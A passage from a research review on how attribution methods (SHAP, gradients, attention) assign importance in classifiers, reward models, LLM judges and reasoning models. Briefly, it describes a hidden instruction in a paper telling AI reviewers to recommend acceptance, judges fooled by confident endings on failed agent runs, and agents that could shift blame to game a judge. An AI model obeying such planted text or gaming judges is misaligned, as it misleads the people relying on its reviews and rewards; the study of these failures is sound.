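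Attention does not always favour surface cues, since here it put very little weight on one that completely determined the label. One likely reason is that an LSTM's representation of each word also contains information about its neighbours. The model can detect "the" by attending to "beer", which puts the weight on the wrong word.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone. In the first test, the models identified the articles almost perfectly. In the second, they selected some of the useless articles and missed some of the useful ones. The classifier receives only the selected words but may not use all of them, so the selection is not a safe explanation of its output.

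In their image experiments, they took photographs of two similar bird species, labelled them positive or negative at random, and added artefacts such as watermarks or blurring only to the positive ones. SHAP did best, but it placed only 69% of the importance on the altered region, which covered 40% of the image on average. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though a missing watermark was just as good a reason to predict the negative label.

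### Adding a word and taking one away

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports the same asymmetry inside a language model. The study used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. A simple classifier, or probe, predicted the sentiment of film reviews from these features. SHAP then scored the features rather than the words in the reviews.

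Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on 100 minimal pairs of two kinds. For removal, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and deleted it. For insertion, they added "it was" and a sentiment word to sentences that had none. They used AUROC to measure whether SHAP scored the changed features higher than randomly chosen others. AUROC is the chance that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

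SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for removals. The removals did affect GPT-2's output, since the gap between its scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of removals, compared with 70% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, making each change too small to detect.

Distance from the last token may be a simpler explanation. The scores describe the model's state at that token, and an inserted sentiment word is always right next to it, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this difference in distance from the effect of adding rather than removing a word.

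In the same study, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 with a nonlinear probe. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed changed features directly inside GPT-2, the scores correlated with the size of the effect at no more than 0.28 and did not correlate significantly with its direction. If all three methods highlight "correct", their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the word matters than it seems.

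They also checked whether the task could be solved just by spotting sentiment words. A classifier that used only a list of such words got 62.9% right on held-out reviews, against 76.1% for a linear probe on the features. The probe's top features correlated only weakly with the presence of a listed word (0.063 on average), so the probe evidently used more than those words. But the list was compiled by hand, and a longer one might have closed some of the gap.

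### What methods highlight when no word matters

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, planted no cues. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless 20-token sequences with random labels. Some datasets consisted entirely of punctuation. The classifiers performed at chance, as expected. Since no position or token predicts the label, each position and each token should be ranked first equally often.

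None of the six methods spread its scores evenly. On sequences of full stops and commas in ModernBERT, the plain gradient method gave much higher scores to tokens at the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients scored full stops higher than commas. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For position, the distance was 0.53 in BERT and 0.66 in ModernBERT with the plain gradient, and 0.11 and 0.16 with integrated gradients.

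In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, a plain gradient score was the best way to find the cue in BERT, but here it is the most distorted. These results are compatible because a cue that fully determines the output can outweigh a method's own biases, which are all that the scores reflect when there is no cue. Most real responses probably fall in between, with several weak cues and no decisive one.

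Chance accuracy shows that no token helps to predict the labels, but the classifier's output may still actually depend more on the first token than on the others. Kamp and colleagues attribute much of the bias to the methods because different methods gave different results for the same model. That is reasonable, but it does not rule out a contribution from the model.

They also tested classifiers that detected causal statements almost perfectly. For BERT, LIME mostly chose verbs such as "produce" and "influence". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients chose a mix of causal verbs, punctuation, articles and topic words such as "climate". On texts without causal statements, the methods chose more punctuation and function words such as "the". A classifier can label a text non-causal because it contains nothing causal, but these methods can assign importance only to words that are present.

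### Cues closer to real text

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used ordinary words as cues rather than invented tokens such as #0, which exist only to signal a label. They wrote each of 1,610 sentences in a female, a male and a non-binary version that differed only in gendered words, and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. When they changed every gendered word in a sentence, the trained models classified at least 98.7% of sentences correctly.

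Integrated gradients did best among the methods tested on BERT, but no method matched a baseline that scored words by how strongly they were associated with each label in the data, without using BERT. For one example sentence, gradient times input scored "she" highly in one version of BERT and the name "Bella" highly in another, although both versions classified accurately overall.

This looks like mismeasurement, but the test cannot prove it. Only the gendered words are useful in the data, yet a pretrained model may still react to "Bella" because of associations from pretraining. Wilming and colleagues found that retraining BERT's word embeddings moved importance towards the gendered words, which they interpret as a sign that some of the importance assigned to other words reflects such associations.

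In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) measured how much GPT-2 relied on a more natural cue, actors' names. They trained it to classify film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When the names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping the negative-review actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. When the names appeared in 1%, the model misclassified nearly every review containing the name associated with the opposite label.

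Swapping names lowered accuracy by 4 points even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and only 80% of those reviews had the matching label. Verdict words are much more common than these names, so a scorer could plausibly learn to rely on one even if writers sometimes use it wrongly.

Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how well importance scores separated the planted names from random ones. LIME and their own method both did better than integrated gradients. Their method finds the attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) that push the model towards a label, then traces the heads' output back to individual tokens. Switching those heads off reduced the average damage done by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that the heads caused much of the effect.

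Their method has a weakness that matters for verdict words. If a model does process the whole sentence, it may store the result at the final full stop. The method would then give the full stop a high score, although it only holds information from the other words.

Most tests on newer language models do not train the model to depend on the cue. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) needs no planted cue because it uses grammar, where the subject of a sentence determines the form of the verb. Other tests hide an instruction in a document and try to trace the model's response back to it. In *AttnTrace* (2025), an attention-based method running on Llama 3.1 8B searched an 18,350-word paper and gave its highest score to the passage that told AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. *PromptLocate* (2025) reports that standard attribution methods locate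 such text less well, and that their scores become less informative when the instruction throws the model off but the model does not follow it.

### Evidence that common word cues do not explain everything

In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe learned from five examples of each relation to recognise which of 16 relations, such as "child" or "crosses", connected two names. It used the information that attention heads had gathered just before the model wrote the second name.

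The probe is linear and its input is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens, so its decision splits into one share per token, which Popovič and Färber call the TokenScore. In a sentence about a bridge over a river, "crosses" scored highly, but so did "bridge", which often appears with the relation but doesn't state it.

To find out how much such words mattered, Popovič and Färber calculated how characteristic each token was of each relation in the probe's training examples. If the probes had mainly learned typical words, the most characteristic tokens should also have had the highest TokenScores. The rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.095 to 0.115, depending on the model. Characteristic words received nearly half of the positive TokenScore, but only 5.3–7.7% of the probes' errors closely followed the word statistics, by a threshold they describe as conservative.

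They conclude that word cues contribute but do not mainly drive the probes. This is evidence against the strong claim that importance always ends up on surface cues, but weaker evidence about how much the probes use such cues. Five examples give only a rough idea of which words are characteristic, and that alone would lower the correlation. The share of nearly half is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the words count as characteristic. The probes did better on relations whose examples used similar wording, which suggests more reliance on word cues.

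We don't know what the correct TokenScores are here, as we would in a planted-cue test. The scores also explain the probe, not the underlying language model. Even the score on "bridge" is ambiguous, because the model's representation of that word may already contain the rest of the phrase.

### When the cue and the content both matter

A planted cue is independent of the text around it, so its importance is known, but this independence also makes it unlike a verdict word, which partly summarises the content. Tests with planted cues can show that a method misses a cue or reports one that isn't there, but they cannot show how a method should treat a word that carries information from the rest of the response.

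A more realistic test would vary the wording and the content separately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does something similar for features that seem to detect reasoning. It first tests the features with inserted tokens, then has a language model write text that contains the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that avoid the pattern. For the jacket problem, the test would add the closing phrase to a wrong solution and remove it from a sound one.

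The scoring used by Bastings and colleagues is also limited because precision covers only the top one or two tokens. A method could rank #0 first, shuffle the other 20 tokens at random and still get a perfect score. That is fine for finding a single flaw in a classifier, but token credit uses the whole ranking, and the order of the remaining tokens determines whether dividing by 0.8 gets more credit than a bullet marker.

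Zhou and colleagues did run one test in which cue and content both mattered. They raised $r$ above 0.5, so that the original image again predicted the label to some extent. Suppose a classifier is always right when it has the cue, guesses when it has neither source of information, and achieves accuracy $a$ from the original content alone. The Shapley values for its accuracy are then

$$\phi_{\text{cue}}=\tfrac12\left[(1-0.5)+(1-a)\right],\qquad \phi_{\text{content}}=\tfrac12\left[(a-0.5)+(1-1)\right]$$

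The credits for the cue and the content add up to 0.5, so the cue's share is $1.5-a$. Since $a$ cannot exceed $r$, the cue should receive at least $1.5-r$ of the credit. At $r=0.8$, for example, the cue should receive at least 70% and the content at most 30%.

SHAP's scores for watermarks followed this pattern: the watermark's share fell as the original image became more informative. For the other artefacts, such as blurring or a change of colour, even SHAP showed no such trend, although it is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues ran this test only on images. The labels in their beer reviews were completely random, so the content held no information about the label that could reduce the credit due to "a" and "the".

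## What importance scores highlight in trained classifiers, reward models and judges

When researchers haven't planted a cue, they usually don't know the correct importance scores. They can still record which tokens get high scores, then change those tokens and see whether the output changes. Attention has been studied this way the longest, and it often goes to separators, punctuation and the first token.

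### Attention to separators and full stops

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured where attention goes in BERT. They ran the model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. BERT puts a classification token at the start of its input and a separator token after each paragraph. The version they used has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

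In layers 6 to 10, the two separators received more than half of the attention. If attention had been spread evenly over 128 tokens, they would have received about 1/64 of it in total. Heads in the early layers attended more to the classification token, and heads in the deepest layers attended more to full stops and commas.

BERT classifiers make their prediction from the final representation of the classification token. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) examined the attention from that token in the output layer and found that the separator received the most on most tasks, while punctuation received the most on the other three. Explaining these classifiers by their highest attention weight would therefore attribute their decisions to a separator or a punctuation mark.

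Clark and colleagues doubt that the separator holds a summary of the paragraph, which might have justified its attention weight. To build a summary, the heads would have to gather information from the whole paragraph when they update the separator, but more than 90% of the attention from a separator went to itself or to the other separator.

"What Does BERT Look At?" suggests that attention heads attend to the separator token when their function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right word 87% of the time. In this head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator, presumably because they have no verb to find. Gradients support this explanation, since from layer 5 onwards, slightly changing the attention to separators would have made almost no difference to BERT's predictions.

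An attention head can put a large weight on a token that contributes little to its output, because the output is a weighted sum of vectors, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, and some of these vectors are very short. Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1, while the word "refund" has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The separator then adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and "refund" adds one of length 0.5 despite its smaller weight. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that special tokens look less important after multiplying the weights by the vector lengths.

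So a high attention weight on a separator is mostly measurement error, at least in BERT. A gradient only tests small changes, though, so removing the separators altogether could still do damage. *A Primer in BERTology* also warns against leaving special tokens out of the analysis, since the classification token seems to hold some information about sentence structure.

### Tokens that collect attention whatever they say

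Larger language models concentrate their attention even more, usually on the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across such tokens while trying to run models on very long texts with limited memory, and named them "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

In their clearest experiment, Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text. When the model kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity was 5,158, which means that the model had stopped working. When it kept the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so the model depends heavily on having tokens at the start of the text, but what those tokens are makes little difference.

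Their explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first tokens are a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to them.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves this intuition for a simple task. The model reads random vectors and must output the average of the vectors so far at the position marked by a trigger token, and zero at every other position. If a position without the trigger put noticeable weight on an ordinary vector, the model would have to shrink that vector to almost nothing to output zero. But it uses the same transformation at the trigger, where it needs the vector to compute the average. At positions without the trigger, it must therefore put nearly all the weight on the start token, whose content never changes.

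The proof covers every position without the trigger when there is a single layer, but with several layers it guarantees only a sink at some position in some layer. Ran-Milo also shows that a kind of attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the task without any sink.

An attention head in Gemma 7B does something very similar on real text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that it responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, whose vector is very short. They also found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the start token in Llama 3.1 405B.

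They argue that sinks are useful because they stop information from spreading too far between tokens. When they changed one word in a sentence, such as "greatest" to "best", the representations of the other tokens changed much more without the start token. Attention to the start token therefore affects the output by limiting how much the other tokens contribute, but it doesn't show which words of a particular response the model relied on.

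*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists full stops, commas, line breaks and light words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in" as sinks alongside the first token, so anyone assigning token credit can't remove every sink by leaving out the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information. Sinks are therefore hard to filter out by attention weight alone, because one must already know how informative each token is.

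Papers disagree somewhat about punctuation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that full stops and line breaks become sinks much as the first token does. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that boundary tokens get 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention per occurrence as content tokens, but from different queries than the start token does, so they are not just substitutes for it. Some of the attention to a full stop may therefore serve a purpose, such as retrieving information about the preceding sentence, in which case the full stop would partly summarise that sentence.

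For translation models, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends keeping only content tokens before any analysis that uses attention weights. That would remove the line breaks and bullets from the jacket response. It would not remove "correct", which is an ordinary word. Sinks explain why attention favours formatting, but they give no reason to expect high weights on verdict words. (Gradient scores can also peak at boundaries, as the section "What happened when models were trained on gradient-based token credit" describes.)

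### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even among ordinary words, it is unclear whether attention shows what a model relied on. The best-known argument that it doesn't is *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). The experiments used LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then average the results with one attention layer, on tasks such as classifying film reviews, news and medical records.

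Jain and Wallace first compared how attention ranks words with how gradients and deleting one word at a time rank them. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the LSTMs, average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset, and agreement with deletion was similarly low. For a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, agreement with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because it has already mixed information from many words into each position before attention is applied.

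"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights could leave a model's prediction unchanged. In one negative film review, the original attention highlighted "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation. Alternative weights highlighted "was" instead and gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. If two sets of weights highlight different words but give the same prediction, neither can show why the model made it.

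They found one exception, which is relevant to verdict words. In hospital records, a few terms almost settle whether a patient has diabetes, and when the model predicted diabetes, moving attention away from these terms did change the output. Attention may therefore be more trustworthy when a text contains a word that reveals the label, though this is not guaranteed. In the beer reviews of Zhou and colleagues, "a" and "the" completely revealed the label but still received little attention.

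Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output, and it would be surprising if it failed. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not make the first false.

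They also tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by less than 0.01. Changing the weights is bound to be harmless there, so these datasets cannot settle the question.

For a fairer test, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. Such models exist, but on most of the datasets their attention could not move as far from the original without changing the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the different sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its neighbours:

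| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The numbers are F1 scores. The original attention weights are evidently not arbitrary, since the simple classifier scored higher with them than with weights it learned itself, and much lower with the imitating model's weights on three of the four datasets.

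This is good evidence that attention finds words useful to the simple classifier, which cannot use context and so benefits most from weights on words that reveal the label on their own. A heavy weight on "correct" would help it a great deal, while a weight on 0.8 would hardly help at all. Attention could therefore pass this test because it favours verdict words.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that quite different attention weights can produce the same predictions, and say that this should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. They defend attention as a plausible explanation. Jain and Wallace's criticism matters more for token credit, because an approximate heat map can still help a person, but a training method uses every weight as if it were accurate. However, Jain and Wallace's experiments used LSTMs with one attention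 layer, and large reward models mix information between words many more times.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reasonably asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would use attention, when other methods are designed to provide them. However, the planted-cue experiments show that those methods are not reliably faithful either.

### Late attention in a reward model that chose wrongly

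In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between two responses to the same prompt, and examined the model's attention. The model processes the prompt with one response at a time and computes the reward from the last token's representation.

Zang divided each test sequence, consisting of a prompt and a response, into ten equal stages and measured the average attention in each. Attention rose fairly steadily from stage to stage when the reward model had ranked the two responses correctly, but rose abruptly in the later stages when it had ranked them wrongly. Zang concludes that in the wrong rankings the model focused too much on the end of the sequence and too little on the prompt.

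That may be right, but the comparison shows only a correlation. Zang did not change the attention in a wrong decision to see whether the decision improved. Difficult pairs could cause both the errors and the late attention, for example if two responses were nearly the same until their last sentences. Some decisions may also have been counted as wrong because the human label was questionable.

In a second experiment, Zang masked the sequences from the front in stages, and accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was gone. Because this experiment changed the input, it is better evidence that the model can maintain its accuracy using only the end of the text. But the two sequences in a pair begin with the same prompt, and masking shared text removes nothing that distinguishes them. A model that used the whole response could also lose little accuracy until the masking reached the parts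 where the responses differ.

Zang blames causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This explanation is incomplete, because the model computes the reward from the last token, which can attend to everything before it. Later tokens can also hold information about earlier ones, so the model may be using the middle of the response indirectly when it attends to later tokens.

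The proposed remedy is to train the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller model that reads both responses together. Average accuracy over six test categories was 68.1%, up from 64.8% for a standard reward model. GPT-4o also compared the responses of two language models, one trained with the new reward model and one with the standard one. The first won 61% of the decided cases on helpfulness and 66% on harmlessness. These gains fit Zang's account but do not prove it, because the extra training changes what the model represents as well as where it attends.

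Because the measurements divide each response into ten stages, they also don't show which kinds of words receive attention. The last tenth could contain a verdict, a final calculation, an apology or just closing punctuation, so the late attention might reflect reliance on a verdict word, a summary of the working or an attention sink.

### Cues that classifiers really use

Attention does not establish whether a model relies on a cue, because it does not show what happens when the text changes. Evidence of reliance is stronger when researchers change the suspected cue itself.

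Negation words such as "nobody" are a well-known cue in the SNLI sentence pairs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) cite work by Gururangan and colleagues (2018), among others, that predicts the relation between two sentences from the second alone. Xu and Gao caution that such a result proves only that a cue exists; a model given both sentences might not use it. Testing whether it does requires new examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label, an approach they credit to Niven and Kao (2019), among others.

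If a classifier fails on such examples, it does rely on the cue, and a high importance score for "nobody" or "not" is correct. The same is true of the sentiment classifiers that relied on ratings such as "7 / 10". But a high importance score for the rating would be a poor training signal for someone learning to write reviews, because they would learn only that a high number helps.

Judges can have similar weaknesses. Xu and Gao mention a study by Advani (2026) in which language models judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks and accepted failed runs that ended in confident language. Ending a failed run this way is close to adding "so this is correct" under an answer of 96.

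### Judges that learned where the reasoning stops

Xu and Gao tested judges that must find the step where an agent went wrong. They used no importance scores, but they changed the cues and measured the effect, and attention studies lack this kind of evidence.

The main test uses 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. Each run has 30 steps and contains one error that the benchmark's builders caused deliberately. In one run, the agent sets off to put a book on the sofa although it has not found a book. A judge should detect this error by comparing the step with earlier ones.

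The benchmark's design accidentally reveals which step is faulty. Its builders caused each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the agent continue. In ALFAgent, the steps after the error contain actions but no written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning therefore finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs (99.7%) without using the content of the text.

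The wording contains a second cue. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot compare steps. It found the error in all 311 runs. Its largest positive weights are on words such as "already", "can", "keeps", "so" and "now", and "not" has a negative weight. In a linear classifier, the weights determine how each word affects the score, so the high scores for these words are not measurement errors.

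However, a classifier does not always need the cues that stand out. In 53 runs the error is a loop, and the reasoning at the faulty step nearly always begins with "Repetitive loop", which more or less names the error. When Xu and Gao deleted this and other recurring phrases and retrained the classifier, it still found 98.4% of the errors. Models that used only the length of the reasoning, with or without the step's position, found at most 28.9%, so length does not explain the result either.

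Formatting played a similar role in smolagents, another system in the benchmark. The reasoning at the faulty step never contained a block of Python code in a certain format, while 45% of the steps before it did. The classifier could have used this surface cue but did not need it, since removing all code from the reasoning raised its accuracy slightly, from 95.2% to 96.2%.

Xu and Gao then tested language models as judges. To move the point at which the reasoning stops, they filled in the missing reasoning after the error, so that it now ran to step 30. They did this in two ways, with one generic sentence repeated at every step or with new sentences about the task. The error itself stayed exactly where it was. The table shows how often each judge found it, in per cent, with two training runs for each fine-tuned judge:

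| Judge | Original text | Generic sentence added | Task-related reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 99.7 and 99.7 | 86.5 and 98.4 | 64.0 and 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before fine-tuning | 5.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning | 100.0 and 99.7 | 70.4 and 40.5 | 2.3 and 0.6 |

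The task-related reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.5 points before fine-tuning and by 31 to 36 points afterwards. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from almost perfect to almost always wrong. On the original text, both fine-tuned judges would have beaten GPT-4.1 by about 41 points, and a leaderboard could not have revealed the problem.

The added sentences might have confused the judges, so Xu and Gao ran several checks. The word-counting classifier cannot detect where the reasoning stops, and the same task-related text lowered its score by only 9 points. Adding the generic sentence to the steps before the error did not lower the fine-tuned judges' scores in the training runs where Xu and Gao tried it, and neither did rewording the reasoning at the faulty step. Text added after the error did lower their scores. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned judges relied on where the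 reasoning stopped.

But the judges had not learned the simple rule of picking the last step with reasoning. That rule would have moved their answers to step 30, and at most 8.4% moved there. Most of the lost answers went to other late steps. With the generic sentence, every answer that the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B lost moved to the step just after the error, where the original reasoning had ended. These judges would have passed a test that checked only whether they follow the cue to its new place.

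An importance score might well have made these judges look sound too, because the cue is missing text, which importance methods cannot score. The last words before the gap belong to the faulty step, so a heat map that highlighted them would look as if the judge had found the mistake by reading it. The importance would appear to fall on content even though the judge depends on a surface cue, which is the reverse of the pattern with verdict words.

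Such a judge would also be a bad source of rewards. An agent that kept writing plausible reasoning after a mistake could shift the blame to a later step, and training would then penalise the wrong step.

The judges without fine-tuning behaved quite differently. Removing all of the agent's reasoning lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 by 44 points, so it clearly used the reasoning. But rewording the faulty step made no detectable difference to GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. They were also much worse at finding the loops, even though the text announces them. GPT-4.1 found 15% of the loops and 68% of the other errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 found 19% and 65%. Loops may be harder to locate for other reasons, but these judges were plainly not just looking for phrases that name the error. (The section "When a text states its own answer" turns to reasoning that contains the answer itself.)

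It is unclear how common such strong cues are outside artificial data. In AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, some errors are artificial and others are natural mistakes that agents made on their own. A classifier that reads only the current step found 65.7% of the artificial errors, and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%. The classifier found 20.0% of the natural errors, and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. The natural errors come mostly from different kinds of tasks than the artificial ones, which may account for part of the gap.

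## When a text states its own answer

The fine-tuned judges in Xu and Gao's experiments had to learn their cue from training data. When a text already contains the answer a model has to predict, the model can copy it without such training. Suppose a reasoning model works through the jacket question before it replies. It divides 80 by 0.8, writes "so the original price was 100 euros", and checks that 80% of 100 is 80. By the time it gives its final reply, "Answer: 100", the number 100 has already appeared twice.

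Verdict leakage occurs when the answer or label already appears in the text from which a model is supposed to predict it. For example, a text may work out a division and state the result, "100", several times before giving it as the final answer. When earlier words are scored by how much they mattered for the final "100", the division will probably get a low score, since deleting it leaves the result in place. The earlier copies of "100" get the high scores. If the scores come from deleting one word at a time, even these copies may score close to zero, because the others remain.

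### How much of the prediction is copying

Reasoning models often write their answer early. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured where Qwen3-8B's eventual answer first appears in its reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 38.7% of cases. Some of these are probably coincidences, since an answer such as 2 can appear in almost any calculation.

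In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a stated answer affects predictions. They gave one model's reasoning to weaker models in ten growing portions and had them answer immediately after each. On AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers, 94.5% of the first correct answers came only once the answer was in the text, counting only problems that the first model got right. The answer tends to appear just as the working is complete, so timing alone cannot show whether the weaker models copied it or followed the argument. But their accuracy rose at almost the same points even though they differed a lot in ability, which fits copying better.

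The result depends on the task and on whether the model must answer immediately. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of the first correct answers came before the text revealed the answer. On AIME, the figure was 88.1% when the weaker models could continue the reasoning themselves. An importance score for the final answer is closer to the case where the model must answer immediately, because the reasoning is fixed and the score measures only the prediction that follows.

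In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found evidence of copying at the level of single tokens. They used pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and the same question about a hexagon, and swapped the internal representation of the answer token in the reasoning between the two. In one example, this swap moved the final prediction up to about halfway towards the other answer. The effect was larger when the reasoning put its answer in the same "boxed" format as the final reply. They suggest that the repeated format activates induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The experiment shows that copying happens, but not how much happens in ordinary responses, because they standardised the closing phrases of the reasoning.

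Attention suggests that answers draw on more than the conclusion. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, found that correct answers to school maths problems also attend to the constraints and the solution plan. However, these answers were short written solutions, which can draw on more of the reasoning than a single number can.

### Importance scores for an answer that is already known

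In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) measured how a stated answer affects importance scores in four small models. Two are ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two are the same sizes but distilled, meaning DeepSeek trained them on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. The test problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems much like the jacket question.

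In this study, Mishra scored attention heads rather than words, replacing each head's output with its average over many texts and measuring how much the model's loss rose on a chosen set of tokens. The loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to those tokens, so it is zero when that probability is 1. Mishra compared three sets of tokens: the final answer with the reasoning before it, the final answer without the reasoning, and the reasoning itself.

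| Model | Loss on the answer after the reasoning | Rise when the reasoning is removed | Share of importance held by one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 0.969 |
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 0.260 |
| Distilled, 7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | 0.996 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 0.00362 | 1.24 | 0.598 |

A loss between 0.0001 and 0.004 means that the models gave the answer tokens a typical probability of 99.6% or more. Without the reasoning, that probability was between 19% and 29%. Mishra calls the difference leakage and attributes it to the answer appearing in the reasoning. That probably explains most of the difference, but removing the reasoning also removes the calculations, and losing those alone would make the answer harder to predict. A cleaner test would delete only the sentences that state the answer.

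When the loss is this close to zero, removing most heads barely changes it, which is the saturation described in "Why the mathematics favours verdict words and negations". In the distilled models, at least 96% of the remaining importance fell on one head out of 336 or 784. The ranking of heads for the answer agreed only weakly with the ranking for the reasoning, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.35.

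Mishra doesn't show that this head does the copying. In the distilled models, the same head also ranked first when the reasoning tokens were the target, so it may do something the model needs for any text. In a preliminary test, removing it alone cut accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller distilled model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because removing one of three randomly chosen heads in the larger model cut accuracy by 45 points.

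### What happens when the scores decide which heads to keep

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing its least important parts, so it tests whether the importance scores lead to good decisions. Mishra removed heads in order of their importance to the reasoning until accuracy fell to about half, then removed the same number using the scores for the answer. The number was 40 or 44 heads in the 1.5B models and 118 in the 7B models.

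| Model | Accuracy lost by scoring the answer instead of the reasoning | 95% interval | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 27.6 points | 18.8 to 37.3 | 5 |
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 32.2 points | 26.4 to 38.6 | 5 |
| Distilled, 7B | −1.1 points | −18.6 to 21.2 | 3 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 20.5 points | −7.4 to 38.4 | 3 |

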